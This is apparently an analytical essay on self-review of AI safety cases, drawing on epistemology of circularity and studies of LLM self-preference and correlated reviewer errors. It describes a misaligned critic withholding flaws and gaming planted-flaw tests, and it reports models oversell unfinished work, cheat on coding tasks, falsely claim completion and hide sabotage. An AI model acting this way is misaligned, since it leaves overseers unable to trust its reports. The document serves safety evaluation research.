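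This suggests a use for self-review that isn't circular. If the developer has other evidence that the model is probably not misaligned, and the model reports no defeaters, the developer can reasonably be more confident that the authors tested the right version and read the logs correctly. But the developer can't count the same result as further evidence about the model's aims. The argument's conclusion, that the support assumes what the case was meant to show, is therefore correct for the claim about alignment but too strong for the rest of the case. However, the claim about alignment is often the one that most needs support.

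### A model that writes the case

All this assumes that people wrote the case and the model only criticised it. A model that also writes the case can mislead by leaving things out. An omission is harder to check than an objection, because an objection is about a specific claim and includes a reason.

An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a safe model passes any given test with probability 0.9, an unsafe one passes with probability 0.5, and the results are independent. If people chose five tests in advance and the model passed them all, that would be strong evidence of safety, because a safe model is (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19, times as likely to pass all five as an unsafe one.

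Now suppose that the model took 20 tests and the case's author chose five passes to present. An unsafe model would pass at least five of the 20 more than 99 per cent of the time, so a determined author could nearly always find five to show, and the ratio is barely above 1. The five results are the same as before and all accurate, so a reader who checked them against the logs would find nothing wrong.

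The reader could discover the problem by asking how many tests there were in total, which is easy to answer if the company keeps a full register of its tests. Omissions in the framing of a case are much harder to see, because there is no register of the claims an author might have made.

A company that wants to use the subject model as an author could reduce the risk by having people choose the top claim, the definitions and the tests, and leaving the drafting to the model. People would then have to do much of the intellectual work that the company presumably wanted the model to do.

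### Can a test show that the critic is honest?

The premise that alignment is the reason to expect honest reporting is also doubtful. A misaligned model may report honestly on most things. If its only fault is cheating at programming tests, it may have no reason to hide a flaw in a table of sabotage scores. And a model with no bad aims might still judge its own work too leniently (see "Do models criticise themselves fairly?"). The developer needs to know how often the critic reports serious flaws, and may be able to measure this directly.

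The natural method is a planted-flaw test. Engineers insert serious flaws into a safety case and give the altered case to the critic. If the critic reports 80 per cent of them, the engineers have an estimate of r that doesn't depend on assumptions about the critic's aims. If the critic behaves the same way in real reviews, this removes the circularity.

The critic may behave differently if it recognises the planted flaws. It might recognise them because engineers introduced them clumsily, so that an edited sentence contradicts a later page, or because it was trained on the original version. Even if it isn't sure that it is being tested, it only has to guess whether the developer already knows about a flaw. A misaligned critic loses nothing by reporting a known flaw and would look bad if it missed one, so it has more reason to withhold flaws that nobody has noticed.

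Suppose a misaligned critic finds 80 per cent of all flaws but reports only those it classifies as planted. If it correctly classifies every planted flaw it finds, it will score 80 per cent on the test. If it also misclassifies one in four of the real flaws it finds as planted, it will report only 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, of real flaws. When the critic reports no flaws in a review, a developer who relied on the test score would put the chance of a fatal flaw at 8 per cent, when it should be about 26 per cent.

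A critic that couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones would have to report both kinds or neither, so its test score would be accurate. The test therefore relies on the claim that the critic can't tell them apart, rather than the claim that it isn't misaligned. This is progress, because people and other models can try to tell the flaws apart themselves and see how well they do. Asking the critic whether it noticed a difference wouldn't settle the matter, since that again relies on its honesty.

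Engineers can insert a wrong version number or delete a log, but they can't easily plant misalignment in the subject model, because a model made misaligned for the test would no longer be the same model. A good score on planted flaws therefore supports the 80 per cent in the row for ordinary flaws, but the 10 per cent for a misaligned model remains a guess.

### The fuel gauge and the coloured cards

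The critic's record can't replace a test with planted flaws if the critic's own reports are used to score it. Suppose a model has reviewed 40 safety cases and reported no fatal flaw in any of them. The developer records "no fatal flaw" as the correct answer for all 40, scores the critic as right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells the example Jonathan Vogel used to introduce the problem in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, forms a belief about how much fuel is in the tank, and notes that the reading matches the contents. After many days she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge happens to be reliable, every step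 appears justified under the theory, yet Roxanne has only compared the gauge with itself, never with an independent measurement such as a dipstick.

The problem also arises outside reliabilism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, develops it for a view first set out by Pollock, whose work on defeaters the engineers borrowed. On this view, if a table looks red to someone, they are justified in believing it is red without first having reason to think their colour vision works. Evidence that it doesn't work would be a defeater. This is close to how busy people treat a critic that has caused no trouble so far.

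Cohen imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first looks red, so he concludes that it is red, and then that his vision worked correctly. He repeats this with each card and ends up with a perfect record. The result is absurd because he knew before he started that he would get it.

Cohen considers the defence that the test could have gone badly. The colours might have seemed to flicker, and the fact that they didn't is some evidence that his vision is sound. He accepts this but doesn't think it is enough evidence. If red things always looked green to him, the cards would look steady and he would meet no defeater. Similarly, a clumsy or erratic critic will probably contradict itself eventually, so a long record without contradictions is evidence against that kind of fault, but a critic that consistently withheld one kind of defeater could have the same record.

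Philosophers disagree about which step in the reasoning fails. Vogel proposes that no one can use a method to justify believing that the same method is reliable. He intends this rule to block the last step, from a good record to reliability. Cohen replies that the problem starts earlier. If looking at cards can't establish that one's colour vision is reliable, it is hard to see how looking at them could establish that one's colour vision has been accurate every time so far. He argues that Vogel's rule, as worded, even rules out the belief that the first card is red.

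The step for a safety team to watch is the earlier one, where the mistake was to write "no fatal flaw" when all anyone knew was that the critic had reported none. A log with 40 entries of "critic reported none" doesn't look like a record of success, and nobody would be tempted to calculate an accuracy rate from it.

Cohen also discusses Jonathan Weisberg's example of a reader who already knows that a newspaper is reliable. She reads the first sentence, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident that the next sentence will be true. Cohen and Weisberg agree that even this small increase in confidence isn't justified. She had already taken the newspaper's reliability into account when she believed the first sentence. Similarly, if a developer has good independent evidence about a critic and the critic reports no defeaters, the developer may treat that result as evidence about the safety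 case, but not as new evidence about the critic.

### The King's investigation

Titelbaum offers a general account of what is wrong with bootstrapping. He starts from an old idea: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows in advance that the investigation won't justify denying it, and knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true. He thinks a correct theory of justification must not allow no-lose investigations, with a few exceptions that mostly involve memory loss.

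Titelbaum's example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to describe his conquests. If the jester has had any, he must tell the truth, and if he hasn't, he must invent some that sound real. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd to say that the king has learned anything, since he would have heard equally convincing stories either way.

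A critic that is certain to report nothing fatal is in the jester's position. This is the r = 0 case in the calculation above, where the chance of a fatal flaw is 30 per cent both before and after the review. A real critic would probably be of some use, because the subject model may not be misaligned, and a misaligned one may make a mistake. The developer might therefore still hear bad news, so self-review is not strictly a no-lose investigation, but it gets closer to one as r approaches zero.

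Developers can apply this by writing down, before running the review, which results would count against the claim that the model is not misaligned, and how likely each result would be if the claim were false. If they can't think of any such results, or can think only of an outright confession, they shouldn't expect much from the review.

### What Alston allows

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) takes a relaxed view of arguments like these and distinguishes two kinds of circularity. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, which makes it useless. It is epistemically circular if nobody could be confident in the premises without already relying on the conclusion. His main example is an argument that sense perception is reliable because, in a long list of perceptual beliefs, nearly all were true. The conclusion isn't on the list, but checking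 the beliefs requires sense perception. To check that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, somebody has to look out of the window, or at a photograph or an instrument reading.

The circularity in a self-reviewed safety case is epistemic. Alston would say that the authors assume in practice that the critic is honest, which they show by cutting short the human review after the critic finds nothing. The case may never state this assumption, and no arrow in its diagram runs from the top claim back to the evidence.

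Alston then argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. If a person is justified in believing that there is a tree ahead because they see one, they don't have to establish beforehand that sight is reliable. They can collect many such beliefs and infer from them that sight is reliable. But they can't use the argument to persuade somebody who really doubts their senses, because that person won't accept the premises. Alston calls this kind of circularity "a veritable Jekyll and Hyde" because whenever he is about to show that it is harmful, it turns out to be harmless.

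Cohen rejects the view that this circularity is harmless. He thinks a theory that lets people vouch for their own colour vision so easily is mistaken somewhere. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* takes an intermediate position, arguing that Alston was right to be uneasy and that his tolerance of the circularity has worse consequences than he realised. Alston himself sounds more pessimistic in a reply to critics, saying that epistemic circularity prevents us from satisfactorily showing that any of our basic sources of belief are reliable.

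A safety team doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Alston's generous view doesn't help it much. A safety case is meant to convince people who haven't yet accepted that the system is safe, such as a regulator, a board or an outside reviewer. On Alston's account, an epistemically circular argument can't persuade a reader who seriously suspects that the model is misaligned.

Alston's tolerance of circularity also depends on a lack of alternatives. He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself. Perception is probably basic, because people have no other way to learn about physical things such as goldfinches. A language model that reviews safety cases is not basic, at least for now. Engineers can read the case themselves, plant flaws in it to test the model, or ask an unrelated model, so they have much less excuse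 for relying on its output alone. But if models become so much better than people at this work that only another model of the same family can check them, they will be basic in something close to Alston's sense. The long chain of AI assessors would lead towards that position.

### How this differs from a conflict of interest

Safety engineers might reply that this problem is not new. The company that built the Nimrod also wrote its safety case, and contractors have always had reasons to keep quiet about bad news. If regulators can manage this problem with contractors, perhaps they can manage it with models too.

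A contractor's situation differs because its interest in approval is much the same whether the aircraft is safe or not. That interest makes the contractor less likely to report flaws in general, but not especially the flaw that matters most. A regulator can therefore estimate the effect from the contractor's past conduct and discount its assurances. If contractors in this position report 40 per cent of fatal flaws, and the prior is again 30 per cent, silence leaves a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. That isn't very reassuring, but the regulator knows roughly how much evidence the silence provides.

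The subject model may have a motive to withhold defeaters only if the safety case's conclusion is false. Its behavior when it has nothing to hide is then no guide to its behavior when it does, so the regulator doesn't know how much to discount its findings. The closest human equivalent is asking an employee suspected of embezzlement to audit the accounts. The audit may be excellent if the employee is innocent and is worthless otherwise, but one would expect a clean report in either case. The solution would be to have someone else do the audit, not to have the employee declare an interest.

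The usual remedies for a conflict of interest can therefore fail to remove the circularity. An outside auditor with no financial stake in the developer has no conflict of interest, but if the auditor saves time by asking the subject model to look for flaws, the review is still circular. A review can also have a conflict of interest without being circular. If a developer's staff are desperate to release the model but use an unrelated critic that they have good reason to trust, the review is not circular, but the staff still choose the prompt, decide how many of the objections to read and judge which ones are serious.

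## Do models criticise themselves fairly?

A model reviewing a safety case about itself may fail to report a serious flaw for three reasons. It may be unable to see the flaw, it may favour its own work without meaning to deceive anyone, or it may see the flaw and withhold it. The reporting rate r in the previous section covers all three, but each needs a different remedy. A stronger critic should help if the model can't see the flaw. If the model favours its own work, the developer can hide who wrote the case or have another model review it. Neither remedy would stop a model from withholding a flaw it has seen.

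### Telling the three causes apart

A developer could test whether a model criticises itself fairly by varying who wrote the safety case and which model it is about. Suppose engineers plant similar flaws in four kinds of case, and a good critic would report 80 per cent of them if nothing interfered. The table gives invented reporting rates for three imperfect critics.

| Author of the case | Model the case is about | Critic that can't see most flaws | Critic that favours its own work | Critic that withholds to protect itself |
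|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | The critic | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| The critic | An unrelated model | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| People | The critic | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| People | An unrelated model | 30% | 80% | 80% |

A critic that can't see flaws does badly on all safety cases. Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, lowers the share of flaws the critic reports only in cases it wrote. Withholding, which means not reporting flaws it has noticed, lowers that share in cases about the critic, even if people wrote them.

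Real results would be harder to interpret. A critic that recognised the flaws as planted might report all of them. One biased towards protecting AI models in general would do badly in every row and look incompetent, so it would be worth adding a safety case for a bridge, where that bias shouldn't affect the result.

Asking the critic why it missed a flaw is much less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's responses often include the caveat that it cannot introspect reliably.

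Nobody seems to have run this experiment on safety cases. The available studies each look at one cause, and most are about self-preference.

### GPT-4 and its own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the usual starting point. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. All three tended to prefer their own, even though the prompt didn't reveal who had written the alternative.

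One argument that this was bias did not need human ratings. If two models judge the same pairs of summaries and agree about quality, the average shares of support they give their own summaries should add up to 100 per cent. They added up to more than that, but this can also happen without bias. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better, and GPT-4 correctly gives them 70 per cent of its support. If Llama 2 can't tell the difference and splits its support equally, the two shares add up to 120 per cent.

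Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether the models recognised their own writing. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5 per cent accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 per cent. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers accept that a correlation doesn't prove it. When they swapped the labels on the XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. Swapping made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2.

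### How much of it is bias?

Later researchers tried to separate bias from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's score for its own answer with an outside "gold" judgment and counts only the difference as bias, so a model doesn't look biased just because its answers are better.

This still leaves the possibility that the judge is simply bad at judging. A model that got a hard question wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one because it can't tell which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control group. Where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer and had the judge choose again:

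excess = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer).

Only the excess counts as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured in the earlier way exceeded the control. The average hides a wide range, as these examples show:

| Judge | Task | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over the control (percentage points) |
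|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The last row uses one of the 2024 datasets. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written that summary itself than when another model had written an equally poor one. Most of the apparent self-preference in the earlier work was probably poor judgement.

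The two large excesses on MMLU are based on only 50 and 58 questions. Still, among the Qwen 2.5 models, the excess on that exam rose with every increase in size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. If that trend continued in current models, self-preference would be worst in the models that developers most want to use as critics. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the bias, and it made the bias worse for some Qwen models.

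### Hidden authors and false labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a task with no prose style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200. They then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

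GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher. But other judges also rated the strong selections highly. The researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

They then added labels, some of them false. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and the true source of the selection made almost no difference.

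So hiding the author's name removes the effect of the label, but it may not remove self-preference altogether, because a model's wording can still be familiar to it. The judges in the 2024 study had no labels in the main comparison, and some of the excess that Roytburg and colleagues measured came from judges reading ordinary text.

The label effect isn't universal. Anthropic tested whether its models rate transcripts more favourably when the prompt attributes them to Claude. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the bias was under 0.2 points out of 10 for that model and for Opus 4.6, but larger for the older Haiku 4.5. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, the coding agents Claude and Codex rated 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned authors, and neither favoured code attributed to its own company's model. Labels may matter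 less for code because code is easier to judge than a list of story ideas.

Removing the author's name from a safety case takes little effort, so developers may as well do it. Hiding which model the case is about is much harder, because the case has to describe that model's tests, training and abilities. A model acting as critic could probably work out that the case was about itself even if every page called it "Model A".

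### Models of the same family

A developer might use another model from the subject model's family as the critic. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for favouritism within model families, using four open-weight families and 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers.

To measure the bias, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same model family's answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make a strong family look biased, because its answers win more often.

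| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.) Under the obvious method, Qwen would have had a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none.

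The bias remained after the researchers controlled for quality, length and style, and a check against human ratings didn't reduce it. It shrank by 61 per cent when they accounted for how predictable each answer's wording was to the judge. They don't claim this proves the cause, but it fits the idea that models favour text that resembles what they would have written.

A critic from the same model family as the author is therefore not neutral, even if it has never seen the case before. But inconsistency was a bigger problem than favouritism, because the judges changed their verdict in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. These models are fairly old, and a current one should be more consistent, but favouritism matters little if a critic can't judge an argument. A critic from another family would avoid this favouritism, though it might still share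 some of the author's mistakes.

### Overselling, and flaws that models mention only when asked

Self-preference studies mostly have a model judge which of two answers is better. A developer also needs to know whether a model reports faults in its own work when nobody has pointed them out. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports, based mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that the models often stopped early on long, difficult tasks, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

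In one case, a model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one step. When asked to show some examples, the model presented them neatly and mentioned no problem, but it immediately identified the flaw when asked whether there were any issues. In another case, Greenblatt had a model merge several solutions to a problem, one of which was blatantly cheating. The model described the differences without clearly flagging the cheating, but confirmed it as soon as he asked.

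These models could evidently identify the flaws, at least when given a hint. That doesn't show they had been withholding them, because the question itself may have pointed them to the problem. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade. He doesn't think they had coherent misaligned goals or were sabotaging his work on purpose. If he is right, overselling is closer to unintended favouritism than to deliberate withholding, but either way the user isn't told about the flaw.

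Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but less than one might hope. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that produced softer reviews. Some reviewers also believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. This suggests that in a safety case, people should write the reviewer's instructions and give it the logs as well as the finished argument.

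Reviewers did better when their instructions named the kind of cheating to look for. This finding is of limited use because a developer who already suspects a particular flaw has done much of the work the critic was meant to do.

This is one experienced user's account, and Greenblatt says his tasks are harder and more autonomous than most people's. But when an AI lab employee objected in the comments to the tone of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, they did not dispute its particular claims. Greenblatt gives about a 70 per cent chance that these exact problems will be greatly reduced within a year, but he expects similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

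### Rates from controlled tests

Models show some of the same behaviour in controlled tests. One method is to give a model a programming task that it can't complete honestly. According to the website All Things How, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45 per cent of the time, the same rate as Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat reduced this to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not the model later admitted them.

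A model's false reports about its own work are closer to the problem with self-criticism. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. It showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action, so 29 per cent is not a general rate of lying. But the increase shows that a newer model can be less honest about a failure than the one it replaces.

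The problem continued in GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. The news site Forkast reports that the model's summaries for users often played down or left out strategies that it had described as cheating in its private reasoning. The model also updated a research draft to say, falsely, that someone had computed and verified an equation.

Cheating of this kind can distort the evidence in a safety case. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. A safety case that quoted only the lower figure could make the model look far less capable than one that quoted the higher figure. METR knew about the cheating partly because OpenAI had caught it through internal monitoring and disclosed it.

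Anthropic calls Opus 5, an even newer model, its most aligned so far on its automated audit, but also found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Overconfidence is a particular problem in a critic, since a developer may read "I found no serious flaws" as the result of a thorough search.

### A model's review of its own safety assessment

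The Opus 5 system card may be the closest thing to a self-reviewed alignment case, because its alignment assessment includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Outsiders can check any objections in such a review, but they can't tell from it how many flaws the reviewer missed.

There seems to be no controlled study of such reviews, and no systematic test of how well models criticise their own developer's safety claims.

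By contrast, Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model invented bad objections to a line of safety research, apparently because it disliked the research. He tried one quick prompt on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and couldn't reproduce this, so the anecdote is weak evidence. But a critic with its own preferences could raise too many objections to some parts of a safety case and too few to others.

### Deliberate withholding

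Experiments have shown that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to. This ability makes withholding a serious possibility, but the experiments give little evidence of how often models would do it uninstructed, because the models in them were following instructions.

Apollo's tests come closer, because they give a model a reason to score badly and let it choose whether to do so. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was the first of its models not to underperform on any of these tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6 per cent on one test in which it had an incentive to stay below 50 per cent. However, in 52 per cent of those samples it showed clear signs of recognising that this was an alignment test, so it may have performed well because it was honest or because it knew it was being tested.

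Forkast's account of GPT-5.6 Sol contains perhaps the most direct evidence of withholding. In 76 per cent of the test runs where the model actively continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it, so it must have known what it was leaving out. Because sabotage was already under way in these runs, the figure does not show how often the model would start it, or how often it would hide a flaw in a safety case.

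Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found no deliberate underperformance. This is mildly reassuring, though a monitor could easily fail to notice if the model left a single defeater off a list.

### From summaries and code to safety arguments

The self-preference figures poorly predict how many defeaters a model would miss. Most of these studies asked models to choose or score answers, not to find faults, and a model could rate its own safety case half a point too high and still list every serious flaw in it. If people wrote the case, the model has no text of its own to favour, but nobody has measured whether it would be lenient because the case is about itself.

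The bias also depends on the type of task. After Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, about 1 per cent of the measured self-preference remained in mathematics, compared with about 21 per cent in following instructions and 32 per cent in truthfulness. More of the bias seems to remain where answers are harder to check, although the multiple-choice exam was an exception. A model will probably judge fairly whether an alignment case reports the right score, but there is more room for bias in judging whether that score is good enough evidence that the model is safe.

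The evidence on overselling probably carries over better. Greenblatt saw most of the overselling on long tasks that were hard to check, and drafting or criticising an alignment case is usually both. A developer who asks a model to write its own safety case should therefore expect some of the same behaviour. For example, the model might list a skipped test as a limitation without making clear that the main conclusion depends on that test.

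## Errors that author, critic and judge share

A critic that is honest and doesn't favour its own work can still miss errors in a safety case, because it can only report flaws that it recognises. Suppose the evaluators in the sabotage case tested one copy of the model at a time, but the company plans to run hundreds of copies that can leave notes for one another. Together, the copies might carry out sabotage that no single copy could. If the author assumed that testing single copies was enough, a critic trained on the same research papers may assume the same. Even if the critic raises the objection, a judge that shares the author's assumption may dismiss it as far-fetched.

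A correlated error is a mistake that several reviewers tend to make together because they share training, data or assumptions. Hiding the author's name or making the critic more honest would not prevent it. Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one would expect.

### Tasks that people judge badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), gives the fullest argument that honest AI systems doing research could produce a badly wrong safety case. It considers a plan in which each model helps to show that the next one is safe, and assumes that the first model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden aim. Each round produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. This estimate can take the form of a safety case.

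They think the problem is that alignment research is full of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Fuzzy tasks lack the clear test of success that a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has. People still do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though they can't say exactly how they do it. On the hard-to-supervise ones, human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much an indirect measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about a model's behaviour in real use, and combining many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties overlap.

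Human scientists have also done badly at such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could discover their mistake and try again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overconfident estimate may lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The argument is weaker for current models, whose misbehaviour people can often spot and correct, than for the much more capable systems the plan is meant to reach.

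### Why people may catch fewer AI errors

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. One is optimisation pressure. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and its reviewers notice 80 of them. Training that penalises those 80 could remove them all. The work would be better, but the reviewers would notice none of the 20 kinds of error that remained.

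AI systems may also make alien mistakes, which people don't look for because they rarely make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it.

The third reason is that copies of a model share weights and training data, so ten copies may all repeat an error that only one or two of ten human researchers would make. Fourth, a larger body of research contains more hidden connections between studies and leaves reviewers less time for each study. Finally, solutions for superhuman systems might depend on arguments that people can't follow.

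These reasons are not equally well supported. Greenblatt's experience of models overselling unfinished work fits the point about optimisation pressure, and there are now good measurements of correlation between models. The point about arguments that nobody can follow is still speculative. The point about alien mistakes is partly encouraging, because human and AI authors don't share errors that people wouldn't make. A mixed team could therefore have fewer blind spots than either group alone, if the people know where to look.

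### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a model that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they might all assume that the "persona selection model" is correct. This theory explains a model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers could be unsound, even if each paper reported its results accurately.

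Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance beforehand that the successor is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. Ten independent results are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if it is not scheming, which lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.02 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers would have come out the same way whether or not the successor was scheming. The chance of scheming is then

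0.2 × (0.9/1024 + 0.1) / [0.2 × (0.9/1024 + 0.1) + 0.8] ≈ 2.5%,

about a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would only lower it to 2.4 per cent. One study that halved the doubt about the theory would lower it to about 1.3 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule of adding up doubts doesn't solve this. The rule works when a claim needs all of its supports to hold, because the sum is then the worst case however the doubts overlap. But the ten papers are alternative supports for one claim, so the danger is treating them as independent when they are not.

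Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Others are hidden, or become important only when circumstances change. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that had set this possibility aside would fail at the same time.

### Would people simply trust the work less?

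One reply to this argument is that people will discount AI research because they know some of it is bad. Millions of machine-written papers might change a company's mind only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort, and people's beliefs would change little.

Careful readers would probably discount each paper, but that doesn't correct for an assumption the papers share. If they gave each of the ten papers half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale), they would put the chance of scheming at about 0.8 per cent, still well below 2.5 per cent. With thousands of papers, even at half weight, they would be almost certain that the successor was safe. The discount has to apply to the whole body of work, and its size depends on how likely the shared assumption is to be false.

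Another reply is that part of the task is less fuzzy than it sounds. Engineers who verify complex systems list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds the list is missing. This method might well uncover the problem of testing only one copy. It helps least when a model behaves differently because it is being tested, which was the most important doubt about the sabotage case.

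The 2008 financial crisis suggests a more pessimistic response. Analysts had priced mortgage securities using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Combining more of their models or testing them on other data from the same period would not have helped, because the error was in the choice of period, and somebody from outside had to question that choice.

If a company kept a register of the datasets and assumptions behind each study, a fault in one dataset would immediately count against every study that used it, but the register would leave out any assumptions that nobody had noticed.

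### Five critics with the same blind spot

Several critics can share a blind spot in the same way that several papers can share an assumption. Suppose five critics each miss a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all five miss the same one is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%,

or about one flaw in 400.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of serious flaws are invisible to all five, while each critic still misses 30 per cent on average. If m is the chance that a critic misses a visible flaw, then 0.2 + 0.8m = 0.3, so m = 0.125. The chance that all five miss a flaw is

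0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 20%.

| Number of critics | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |

A developer who tested the critics one at a time would get the same miss rate in both situations. But if the safety case had a 30 per cent chance of a fatal flaw before the review and all five critics reported nothing, that chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent with independent critics and only to about 8 per cent with critics that have the blind spot.

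A planted-flaw test can reveal some shared errors if engineers count the flaws that every critic misses. If they plant 100 flaws, five independent critics would usually find all of them as a group, while five critics with the blind spot would all miss the same 20 or so. But engineers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the test won't reveal blind spots they share with the critics.

### When two lists of defeaters agree

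Capture-recapture, the fish-counting method used earlier to estimate how many defeaters people and a model had both missed, treats a large overlap between two critics' lists as evidence that little is left to find. According to the survey *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using it in 1992 for inspections, in which people read code or design documents to find defects. A team needs some way to decide whether to inspect a document again, because inspections found only 57 per cent of defects on average in a review cited by El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*.

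Suppose one critic lists 20 defeaters and the other lists 18. As before, multiplying these two numbers and dividing by the number of defeaters on both lists gives the estimated total.

| Defeaters on both lists | Different defeaters found | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| 16 | 22 | 22.5 | 0.5 |

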